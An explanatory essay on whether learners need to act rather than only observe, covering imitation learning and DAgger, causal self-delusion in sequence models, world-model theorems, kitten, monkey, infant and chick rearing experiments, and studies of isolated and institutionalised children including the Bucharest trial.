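Acting helps a learner only if its choices don't depend on the confounder. A doctor who prescribes the pill to patients who look robust will see the same misleading 78%, despite having chosen every prescription. But a student who reads the results of a randomised trial can learn the true 60% without treating anyone. The theorem distinguishes data that contain interventions from data that don't, whoever intervened. This is not the same as the distinction between active and passive learning, although a passive learner depends on someone else having intervened.

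### How a copier's errors compound

A learner that only watches has another problem when it starts to act, even if nothing is hidden from it. In imitation learning, a program studies recordings of an expert and learns to predict what the expert would do. A program that has learned to drive this way may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The expert never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of steering back, and the program is more likely to make another error.

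Suppose each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copier acts differently from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that over *T* steps, the copier's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. The *T* is squared because the copier has *T* chances to make a first error, each with a probability of about ε, and one error can spoil up to *T* steps.

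With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, *T*²ε is 100, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss depends on the task. If one slip ruins every step from then on, the expected number of bad steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99^*t* for *t* from 1 to 100, or about 37. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula, which they credit to Kääriäinen, for a milder example in which a second slip cancels the first. It gives about half a mistake over ten steps and about 29 over 100, so making the task ten times longer produces more than fifty times as many mistakes.

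Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The copier first trains on the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation the copier reached. The program adds these answers to the recordings, retrains the copier on all the data and repeats the process. The copier therefore learns how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

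Under the theorem's conditions, the extra cost is at most about *u* × *T*ε, plus a constant that does not grow with *T*. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the error rate is 0.01 and there are 100 steps, the main term is 1 instead of 100.

The condition on *u* matters most. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* stays small however long the task is. But if a wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and correction may not improve the guarantee. The error rate in this bound is also different, because it covers the situations the copier itself reaches, where matching the expert can be harder than on the expert's own route. The proof requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to *u* × *T*, a penalty function of a suitable mathematical form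 and, in its simplest version, unlimited examples in each round.

These results are a good reason to let a learner act before anyone relies on it. A learner that only copies an expert is in much the same position as the passive kitten in a well-known carousel experiment, which was carried along while another kitten walked. But the two game-playing learners trained with DAgger acted inside games. They needed an environment that responded to their actions and an expert to supply the correct ones, and both could be software.

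### Models that treat their own choices as evidence

DAgger corrects a copier that ends up in unfamiliar situations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a different fault, which can affect even a copier that has learned the expert's behaviour perfectly. The paper studies sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a series.

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert knew, will learn that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both predictions are correct as long as the expert is the one opening the box.

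When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, in line with its probabilities. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the opened box held the prize in every recording. The correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. It has the same structure as the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of robustness. In Pearl's notation, the model calculates P(prize | open) when it should calculate P(prize | do(open)). Ortega and colleagues say that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

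Observing the effects doesn't always remove the delusion. In a second example, a model imitates an expert playing a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows the best arm, chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model isn't told which arm is best, but it observes the payouts.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by three. But if the model counts its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any given other one. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds, so the model assigns arm 3 a higher probability of being the best after every losing pull. In one of the three runs that Ortega and colleagues published, the model pulled arm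 3 in nineteen rounds out of twenty and won only five times. Two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. When the calculation treated the model's pulls as interventions, all three runs settled on the best arm.

A language model has the same problem when it predicts the next word from text that includes its own sentences. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and offers cheeseburgers again the next time. They also warn that retraining a model on text it generated would confirm its biases.

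More recordings would not solve the problem, even if they included every possible sequence of events, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them. In Ortega and colleagues' solution, which resembles DAgger, the model acts during training, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. A developer who has only recordings has to make assumptions about what the expert knew, and the researchers did not know how to build those assumptions into the training.

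The delusion disappears if nothing relevant is hidden from the model, and it is small if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden facts. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids it, because the calculation treats an action as something the agent sets rather than as evidence of what someone knew. A developer could therefore correct this fault by training the model in a closed environment, provided the model can observe the effects of its actions there.

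### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

Pearl has argued that a system which only fits recorded data cannot get beyond the first level of his hierarchy, whatever it is trained to optimise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, replied that recorded data can include experiments. The data in a scientific paper come from interventions, even though the reader did not carry them out. An online account of how someone fixed a faulty program also records interventions.

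The researchers asked whether a system could learn how to experiment by studying other people's experiments, and then use the method on something new. Their first task had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed with each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. The learner trained only by copying recordings of this expert.

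To check that the system had learned a method and not a set of facts, the researchers left out of training every network in which D affected E, even indirectly. They then let the trained system act in new networks where D had a strong influence on E. It carried out the experiments, discovered the connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Because simpler rules might also have earned some reward, the researchers compared the system's choices with those of four such rules. Two used only correlations, one repeated whichever action had given the highest value, and one chose the action that had changed the goal variable most. The system's choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched any of these. In further tests, the system could not succeed just by watching the new network and had to intervene in it.

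In a version with ten variables, the system received a cue showing which five were relevant. It learned to experiment on those and leave the others alone, even for combinations it had never seen in training. Another task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The learner could change an object with a "magic wand" to find out which feature earned a reward. It learned much better if it also had to predict explanations in words, such as that shape was the relevant feature and this object was the only square.

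Explanations helped even when the recordings alone did not show which feature determined the reward. In one set, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. Learners that had to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied the missing causal information, so a learner given wrong ones would probably have learned the wrong cause.

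Finally, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They described the objects in words and included four worked examples in the prompt. The relevant feature was always one of two in the examples and the third in the test. Chinchilla could apply the method to the new feature only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well, so the test shows what the model could do with good guidance rather than what it would do unprompted.

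These findings are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because the experts in the two studies differ. The expert with the boxes knew something the learner didn't. The expert with the five variables began by experimenting, so the recordings contained everything the expert's later choices depended on. Records are therefore most useful when they include how people found something out. Many records on the internet include this, but many others include only what someone did.

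Lampinen and colleagues note that their networks were small and had no feedback loops, and that few experiments were possible. They expect systems that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good. But the study does refute the view that a passively trained system can never learn to investigate causes. Such a system can learn the method from records, though it needs something to act on before it can use the method to discover anything new.

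### What a capable agent must have learned

The results so far start from a learner's data. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead asked what an agent must know if it performs well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor can't relearn by making random decisions and seeing who recovers, and so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

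They proved that anyone who knew such an agent's best decision after every change in a large set could reconstruct the causes in the environment. The set includes forcing any variable to a value, altering it by a fixed rule, and making any of these changes with some probability. As the probability of a change rises, the agent's best decision may switch. The point at which it switches depends on the probabilities in the environment, so someone who knows enough of these points can work out both those probabilities and which variables influence which. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causes.

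The theorem assumes the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine how good the decision was, as when the agent labels an image. It also assumes the best decision depends on what the environment is like. Even then, it holds only for almost all environments. The exceptions are those where a variable happens to make no difference to the expected result. The most demanding assumption is the range of changes the agent must handle. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned less of the causal structure.

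*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that do affect their environment and pursue goals over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, these probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances. For every goal of up to *n* stages, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

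Given such an agent, one can work out the environment's probabilities by offering it choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it with an unknown probability *p*. The agent may aim either for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pushes or for it to open more than *k* times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it switches from one goal to the other when *k* is around 70, then *p* is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in an estimate of this kind is at most

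√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 when *n* is 11 and about 0.07 when *n* is 101. Agents that can manage longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate world models. A second theorem shows that an agent need not contain a world model if it only has to get its next step right.

Richens and colleagues present this as an answer to Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world as its own model. It is a good answer for an agent that can reach many distant goals, but Herbert, which picked up cans, was not one. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

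Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments the agent cannot fully see. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires them to succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also proved that an agent needs to manage far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

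None of these theorems shows how an agent must acquire its world model. Their premises concern only what the agent can do, so the theorems apply equally to an agent that learned from recordings, learned in a simulator or had another agent's program copied into it. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained from records of randomly chosen actions in an environment with 20 states. The method recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a world model from recordings of a video game, is a larger example.

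The theorems show that an agent that copes with a wide range of changes must have a causal model, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations alone generally don't determine one. So either the training data must contain interventions, or the agent must have correct assumptions from some other source. Richens and Everitt similarly write that no training scheme can teach an agent a causal model that its data leave undetermined.

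In a closed environment, those interventions would have to come from the stored records or the simulators. Richens and colleagues argue that where nobody can learn an accurate enough model in advance, an agent will need to learn while it acts, and can then learn only as fast as the environment responds.

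## Controlled experiments on animals and infants

A baby who starts to crawl early also sees more of the house, handles more things and gets more warnings from adults, so we can't tell from watching ordinary babies how much of their progress comes from acting. In animals, researchers can separate these influences by controlled rearing, which means raising an animal from birth in an environment where the experimenter sets every input. If two groups differ in one input and later differ in one ability, that input matters for that ability. Nobody has measured general intelligence in kittens, and kittens don't learn language, so the results concern particular abilities, mostly in seeing and moving.

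### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1963. They used ten pairs of kittens. Eight pairs lived in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, and the other two pairs had some earlier exposure to light while a holder kept them from walking. Then, for three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked in a harness around the inside of a striped drum. Bars transmitted its movements to a small box carrying the other kitten, so both saw nearly the same stripes pass at the same speed. The kitten in the box could move its head and legs, but moving its legs did not move the box.

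The sessions continued until the walking kitten passed a test of paw placement. A normal kitten lowered towards the edge of a table stretches out its paws before it touches anything. The riders did not, although they had spent the same number of hours seeing. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives the exposure as three hours a day for eight weeks, but Held and Hein's own table lists between 9 and 63 hours in total.

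Held and Hein also used the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far beneath it on the other. They placed each kitten 12 times on a board between the two sides. Every walker stepped down on the shallow side all 12 times, while the riders chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Held and Hein concluded that kittens must produce their own movements to learn to guide them by sight. But after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the riders passed both tests.

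In a later experiment, Held's team let kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while riding. Bermejo and colleagues report that the kittens passed the cliff test when using the eye that had been open during walking, but failed it when using the other. Since the same kittens could pass with one eye, riding had not made them generally timid or slow to respond. But a kitten may take less interest in what it sees while riding, which could also explain the difference between the eyes.

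Richard Walk, who helped invent the visual cliff, suspected that a lack of interest, rather than a lack of active movement, kept kittens from learning to judge depth. He and his colleagues raised one group of kittens in stationary carts facing toy cars that raced around a track. A second group could make a go-cart move by lifting their heads against a switch. Neither group could walk around, but both could later tell the shallow side of the cliff from the deep side. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

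The kittens that watched toy cars are stronger evidence against Held and Hein than those in the go-cart, which still responded to its rider. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, reply that even the kittens watching toy cars could move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how such movements changed the view. They could, but the carousel riders could move their heads too, and they still failed. The difference between the two groups seems to have been how much they attended to what was in front of them. Froese and Ortiz-Garin also mention another reading of the original result, that the carousel riders saw depth perfectly well but had not yet learned to connect what they saw with their legs, which fits how quickly they recovered.

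Held found similar effects in human adults. People who looked at their hands through a prism, which shifts everything to one side, learned to correct for the shift if they moved their own hands but not if an experimenter moved them. People wearing prisms also adapted when they walked but not when they rode in a wheelchair, even if they controlled it themselves, so choosing where to go was not enough. Other laboratories had trouble repeating such results, and some found that people adapted without moving at all.

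A cleaner experiment would give two learners identical movements and sensations but let only one choose the movements, which is difficult to arrange. In a recent version of the carousel, pairs of mice stood on large balls in front of screens with their heads fixed, and one mouse's steps turned both balls and moved both pictures. The visual part of the brain developed properly only in mice whose steps matched the picture. But the passive mouse could still try to step another way, so its movements and its view often disagreed, and this mismatch alone could have impaired its visual development.

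Froese and Ortiz-Garin avoided the mismatch in sensations by having two blindfolded adults hold devices attached to the same sliding bar. The devices turned the distance to an object into vibration. One person moved the bar, which carried the other's hand along, and both then judged which of two objects was wider. Across 35 pairs, the researchers found no evidence that the person in control perceived the widths better. However, some participants said they had used strategies that did not involve perceiving space, and a simple judgement by adults may not show how infants learn to see.

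### Monkeys raised alone

*Total Social Isolation in Monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) describes experiments in Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin that deprived newborn rhesus monkeys of company rather than movement. The monkeys lived in closed steel chambers where they saw no other animal and no person. Six stayed for three months, four for six months and four for a year. On release, the three-month group went into shock, and one monkey refused to eat and died. The survivors were soon playing with others. The six-month group hardly played with normal monkeys. The monkeys isolated for a year did not play at all, and the researchers ended the play sessions because the normal monkeys were hurting the isolated ones.

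Isolation did much less damage to the monkeys' ability to learn. Harlow, Schiltz and Harlow (1969) tested isolated monkeys on standard problems, such as finding out which of two objects covers a piece of food. Once the monkeys were used to the apparatus, they did about as well as other monkeys. Without that familiarity, a monkey may be too frightened to approach the tray and will score badly however well it can learn. The isolated monkeys also got faster at new problems of the same type, which psychologists treat as a sign of learning how to learn. Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz (1973) found that monkeys raised in a rich environment did better than isolated ones at the harder problem of picking the odd object out of a set, but not on simpler tasks.

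Some of the social damage was also reversible. Suomi and Harlow (1972) took four male monkeys that had spent six months in isolation and housed them with normal three-month-old females, which clung to them and did not attack. After about half a year, the males behaved almost normally. Earlier attempts with companions of the same age had failed, so the kind of companion mattered more than simply having one.

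These monkeys had no companions, but they could still move, feed themselves and handle the objects in the chamber. The studies therefore show that monkeys need company for normal social behaviour, but need it much less for solving problems with objects. They don't show what a human child loses by growing up without conversation, which studies of institutionalised children address more directly.

### Giving babies experience early

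Researchers cannot deprive babies of experience, but they can provide it early. Babies who have just begun to crawl show little wariness of heights, and become wary over the following weeks. In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013), Joseph Campos, Audun Dahl and their colleagues tested whether moving about causes this change or whether both simply come with age. They randomly assigned babies who could not yet crawl to drive a small motorised cart or to receive no such training. When an experimenter later lowered the babies towards the deep side of a visual cliff, the drivers' hearts sped up, while the other babies' did not. Drivers also reacted more when the walls of a room moved past them, which suggests that they had learned to use motion at the edge of their vision to sense their own movement.

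Because the babies who drove were chosen at random, age and temperament can't explain the result. But the other babies didn't ride as passengers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of being carried around. The experiment does show that babies can learn something about heights by driving with a joystick, without using their legs.

In *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, Karen Adolph, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue (2014) doubt that babies acquire a fear of heights, because babies often approach a drop happily, explore its edge and then decline to go over. What babies learn is also specific to one way of moving. A baby who avoids a drop as an experienced crawler will step over the edge a few weeks later as a new walker. If they are right, babies learn by acting what they can do with their present bodies, and have to relearn some of this when their way of moving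 changes.

Three-month-old babies can't yet grasp objects, so Needham, Barrett and Peterman (2002) gave them "sticky mittens" that stuck to toys. After about two weeks of short sessions, these babies explored objects more than untrained babies did. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) then reported that the mittens also affected how babies understand other people. Babies who had first played with the mittens looked longer when an actor reached for a new toy than when she reached for the old toy in a new place, as if they had expected her to keep the same goal. Babies who watched the actor before playing with the mittens showed no such difference.

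Later work has weakened both findings. Williams, Corbetta and Guan (2015) compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones and found that the sticky ones didn't help babies learn to reach. If anything, the babies in ordinary mittens did better. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2021) reviewed the method critically and argued that the evidence was weak and open to other explanations. For example, a toy that moves with the baby's hand may just attract more attention, much as the toy cars did for Walk's kittens.

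Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested three-month-olds who could not yet pick things up. When an actor's touch made an object change, the babies looked longer if the actor had reached for it by an unnecessarily long route. The effect disappeared if there was a short delay between the touch and the change. So babies seem to have some understanding that people cause changes before they can cause many themselves by reaching. Practice at grasping may still improve that understanding, but it doesn't appear to be its only source.

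### Chicks raised with a single object

A kitten or monkey needs a parent, and experimenters cannot control what it learns from that parent. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* makes this point about primates, rodents and pigeons. But a chick can walk on the day it hatches and grow up without a caregiver. Justin Wood, a psychologist now at Indiana University, has built automated chambers in which a computer shows a chick everything it will see and records its behaviour day and night.

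*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Wood's original experiment with 35 chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, a single virtual object appeared on one wall or the other, turning back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Wood used this attachment as a test in the second week, showing the familiar object on one wall and a new object on the other. He counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more of its time near the familiar object.

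The chicks recognised their object from the view they knew and from 11 ranges of views they had never seen. They succeeded even when the unfamiliar object matched the known view more closely, pixel by pixel, than the new view did, so comparing pixels would have led them to the wrong object.

Wood's laboratory has also identified what this ability depends on by changing one thing at a time. Chicks need to see objects move slowly and smoothly. If an object moves too fast, their memory of it becomes distorted in the direction of the movement. The object's surface also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

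Other abilities need much less experience, or persist despite experience that contradicts them. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes chicks raised in a virtual world where objects moved to another place every time they went out of sight. The chicks saw this thousands of times but still searched as if hidden objects stay where they are. A learner that only fitted its experience would have expected the objects to move. Chicks also avoid the deep side of the visual cliff from the start, according to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, whereas kittens raised in the dark need about a week of light before they do. Evolution has given some species more knowledge in advance than others.

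Experience can also begin before birth. *Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line*, a study of 100 chicks, compared birds from eggs incubated in the light with birds from eggs kept in the dark. Even an ability present at hatching may therefore depend partly on the environment inside the egg.

### Neural networks trained on what the chicks saw

If an animal has seen only one object and can recognise it from a new angle, that looks like evidence for inborn knowledge. Pandey and colleagues tested this by giving neural networks the same visual surroundings as the animal. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, had a simulated animal move around and turn its head, and recorded 10,000 images in each of four rearing conditions. The networks started with random parameters and trained only on those images, without labels.

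One training method uses the timing of images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more alike for images that occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other and less alike for other pairs. Images this close in time usually show the same object. This training raised a small network's score from 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%, to 77.2%. Networks trained with several other methods averaged between 68.5% and 82.6%. The networks trained on timing also tended to do well or badly on the same views as the chicks.

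Some of the success came from the networks' design. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in an assumption about how images are organised. The largest of these scored 76.1% with no training. Transformers, which lack that assumption, also learned the task, but somewhat less well. The scoring was also easier than the chicks' test, because a simple classifier received labelled examples of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views before it had to identify them from the last one. The networks still did better than chance when the classifier got examples from just one range. The researchers also tested time-based networks without labels, and most of these distinguished the familiar object from the new one.

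The researchers then trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults going about their lives. Some did better with this richer material, some did worse and some did equally well, so seeing only a white room with one object in it did not much limit the networks' ability to recognise these two objects. The networks also did not need more visual experience than the chicks, since the 80,000 images in the largest training sets correspond to roughly four hours of a chick's life, allowing for sleep.

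Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, investigated which properties of the images mattered. They tested whether transformers grouped 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours, by shape or by colour. Untrained networks grouped them by colour. After training on images from the virtual chamber, all but the smallest networks grouped them by shape. Shuffling the order of the images prevented this. The networks also did worse if the simulated animal kept its head still, jumped from place to place or stayed on a single line through the room. In one of these conditions, four out of ten networks of the same size learned to group by shape, compared with nine out of ten when the animal explored freely. Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in nearly every condition except the shuffled one, so built-in assumptions can replace some of the variety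 that movement provides.

The training program complicates this result because it also altered images at random, for example by removing or shifting their colours, which trains a network to give colour little weight. When the researchers trained networks on the adults' videos without these changes, the networks kept grouping by colour. A filter that imitated the human eye, with colour only in a small central area, worked in place of the changes, but filters with a larger coloured area did not.

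None of these networks chose where to look. They trained on recordings of the simulated animal wandering about, so they were in the same position as the riding kitten, but they still learned. Movement helped because it produced many linked views of the same thing, and a recording of another animal's movement also contains those views. By contrast, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes artificial agents that controlled their own movements in a virtual chamber and were rewarded for curiosity. They learned to stay near the object, as imprinted chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar views. The two studies measured recognition differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but acting alone did not make the agents learn as well as chicks.

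A 2026 review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies*, combines these results into a general theory. It proposes that intelligence develops when a flexible, general-purpose brain adapts to the experiences that a specialised body produces. In this account, the body's activity before birth gives the brain its initial organisation, its later movements produce varied views, and its sense organs filter what comes in. The experiments support the theory fairly well for seeing objects, although the chicks that ignored thousands of jumping objects are difficult to explain by flexible learning alone. No one has run such an experiment on reasoning or language, so there is no comparable support for extending the theory to intelligence in general.

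The theory also makes a body less important than its title suggests. If a body matters because of the data it produces, a learner without one could use data from someone else's body, as the networks did. Skills like the kittens' paw placement are harder cases, because the learner has to match what it sees to its own movements.

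## Children raised in isolation or in institutions

Experimenters may not raise a child the way Wood raised his chicks, controlling everything the child sees, so researchers have had to study children mistreated by their families and children in state orphanages. The famous cases, such as Genie's, come from families, but the orphanages supply much better evidence. The famous cases rarely show development free of human nurture, although James Madison University's *The Forbidden Experiment*, part of a textbook on child development, treats them as a substitute for the experiment on that basis. One of the book's examples, a boy called John, was about five when people found him living with monkeys. He had probably been there for about a year, so he had already spent some four years among people.

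### What Genie learned and did not learn

Genie is the pseudonym of a girl from Arcadia, California. When she was about 20 months old, her father began keeping her in a locked room, where he usually strapped her to a child's toilet or tied her down in a crib. He forbade the family to talk to her, gave her almost nothing to look at or handle, and left her severely malnourished. The authorities took her into care in 1970, when she was 13. She could barely walk and seemed to understand only a few words.

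The linguist Susan Curtiss studied Genie for several years and published a book about her in 1977. Victoria Fromkin, Curtiss and their colleagues had described Genie's early progress in 1974. Genie picked up words quickly, including words for colours and shapes, and soon joined two or three together. She could describe events from before she had any language, such as her father hitting her with a piece of wood. But Curtiss reported that Genie's grammar stayed far behind her vocabulary. After years of practice, she still left out most of the small grammatical words and endings in English sentences, and she confused "you" with "me".

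Her other abilities developed better. Curtiss reported that on nonverbal tests, Genie gained about a year of mental age for every year after her discovery. She was also exceptionally good at recognising pictures from fragments. Fromkin's team played different sounds to her two ears at once and concluded that she processed speech mainly in the right half of her brain, although she was right-handed and most right-handed people use the left. They suggested that the left half had gone without language for so long that it could no longer develop this function. If they are right, Genie had missed a sensitive period for learning grammar.

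Peter Jones, another linguist, disputed this account of her grammar in 1995. He re-examined the published examples of Genie's speech and argued that Curtiss's later writings understated what Genie had learned. Mayberry, who studies how the age of first exposure affects language, notes that Genie learned some English with intense instruction but could not maintain it in adulthood. By then Genie had lived in several foster homes, and carers in some of them had mistreated her. These experiences may have caused the loss.

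### Isabelle and the Czech twins

In the 1940s the American sociologist Kingsley Davis wrote about a girl he called Isabelle, whom the authorities in Ohio found when she was about six and a half. Her grandparents, ashamed that her mother was unmarried, had shut mother and child in a dark room. The mother was deaf and did not speak, so the two communicated by gesture. Isabelle had rickets, a bone disease, from poor food and lack of sunlight, and she made only croaking sounds. Specialists at first thought she had a severe mental disability. With intensive teaching, she was speaking in sentences within a few months. By eight and a half she had reached a normal level for her age, having covered about six years of development in two.

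Davis compared Isabelle with Anna, whom the authorities in Pennsylvania found at nearly the same age. Anna had spent most of her life alone in an upstairs room. She learned to walk, follow instructions and say a few phrases, but she never caught up, and she died at ten. Isabelle had her mother's company and then expert teaching. Davis also thought Anna might have been born with a disability, so we can't tell from the comparison how much her mother's company protected Isabelle.

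The Czech psychologist Jarmila Koluchová began following identical twin boys in 1967, when they were seven. They had spent most of their first year in a children's home and then about six months with an aunt. After that, their father and stepmother kept them in an unheated room and sometimes a cellar, and beat them. When the authorities intervened, the boys could hardly walk or talk, did not understand what pictures were, and had a mental age of about three. Two sisters later fostered them. At 14, both boys had average IQs of about 100, and as adults they completed vocational training and had families.

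These recoveries show that more than five years of severe deprivation doesn't always leave a child less intelligent for life. Genie may have done so much worse because she was 13 when her isolation ended, while Isabelle and the twins were six or seven. But she had also been alone, while each of the other three had someone to communicate with throughout. The twins had also spent about 18 months among other people before their confinement.

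### Why single cases prove little

Morgan, in *Critical Period in Language Development*, advises against drawing conclusions from children like Genie. They were short of food and company as well as language, and some may have had learning difficulties before they were isolated. A doctor who saw Genie as a baby thought she might have a disability. Curtiss argued that her steady progress on nonverbal tests made this unlikely, but nobody could know how Genie would have developed in an ordinary home.

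The same doubt is stronger in the case of Victor of Aveyron, who was about 12 when he came out of the woods in southern France in 1800. Nobody knows how he had lived before that. A young physician, Jean Itard, spent about five years teaching him, but Victor learned to read only some words and hardly learned to speak. The chapter *What Sign Language Reveals about the Critical Period* (2014) concludes that he could not have acquired French Sign Language either, although he had worked out a rudimentary way of using objects to communicate. But Philippe Pinel, a leading psychiatrist of the day, thought that Victor had been disabled from the start, and the psychologist Uta Frith later suggested that he was autistic. If so, his family might have abandoned him because of his disability, which would then explain both his isolation and his poor progress.

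The story of Amala and Kamala is probably untrue. Joseph Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage in Bengal, claimed to have rescued the two girls from a wolves' den in 1920. His diary describes them walking on all fours and howling at night. In a 2007 book based on archival research, the French surgeon Serge Aroles concluded that Singh had invented the story. According to Aroles, Singh wrote the diary years after the supposed events and had photographs staged after both girls had died.

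Eric Lenneberg, whose 1967 book made the critical period for language famous, did not think cases of children raised in isolation could test it. Lecture slides from UC Irvine quote his view that these cases show only that life in closets, forests and wolves' dens is "not conducive to good health or normal development". A proper test needs many children, and which of them stay deprived must not depend on their own health or their parents' behaviour.

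### The Bucharest trial

Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania restricted contraception and abortion, and tens of thousands of children ended up in state institutions. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, which reviews earlier studies of institutions in several countries, reports that children who left institutions for families later generally had lower IQs than those who left sooner. But families may choose the healthiest children first, which would produce the same pattern even if institutions did no harm.

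For the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Nelson and his colleagues (2007) screened 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for abandoned young children. They excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes or clear signs of damage from alcohol before birth. They randomly assigned the other 136 by drawing numbers from a hat, with 68 going to foster care and 68 staying in the institutions. Bucharest had almost no foster care, so the researchers recruited 56 families, paid the foster parents a salary and arranged regular visits from social workers. For comparison, they also tested 72 local children who had always lived with their own parents.

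The researchers did not stop the authorities from moving children out of institutions, and at 54 months only 20 of the 68 children assigned to stay were still in one. The analysis still counted every child in the group to which they had been randomly assigned. This kept the comparison fair but probably understates the harm of staying in an institution.

The average scores in the table for 42 and 54 months come from Nelson and his colleagues. Those for age 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). The children took a different test at each age, so a drop across a row doesn't necessarily mean that a group was getting worse.

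| Group | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

Foster care raised scores by about eight or nine points at each of these ages. Fox, Almas and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Severe Psychosocial Deprivation and Foster Care Intervention*, tested the children again at eight, and Almas, Degnan and colleagues (2016), in *IQ at age 12 following a history of institutional care*, tested them at 12. Humphreys and colleagues reported differences of 5.3 to 8.6 points across all the earlier tests. The benefits of early programmes for disadvantaged children often fade, so this persistence is unusual. At 18, the largest gain was 11 points, in verbal comprehension. The gain of about six points in reasoning with shapes and patterns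 could have been due to chance.

Even the fostered group was about 21 points behind the local children at 18. We can't attribute that whole gap to the institutions, because only the choice between foster care and an institution was random, not which children grew up with their own parents. The institutionalised children weighed over half a kilogram less at birth, on average, and may have had worse care before birth.

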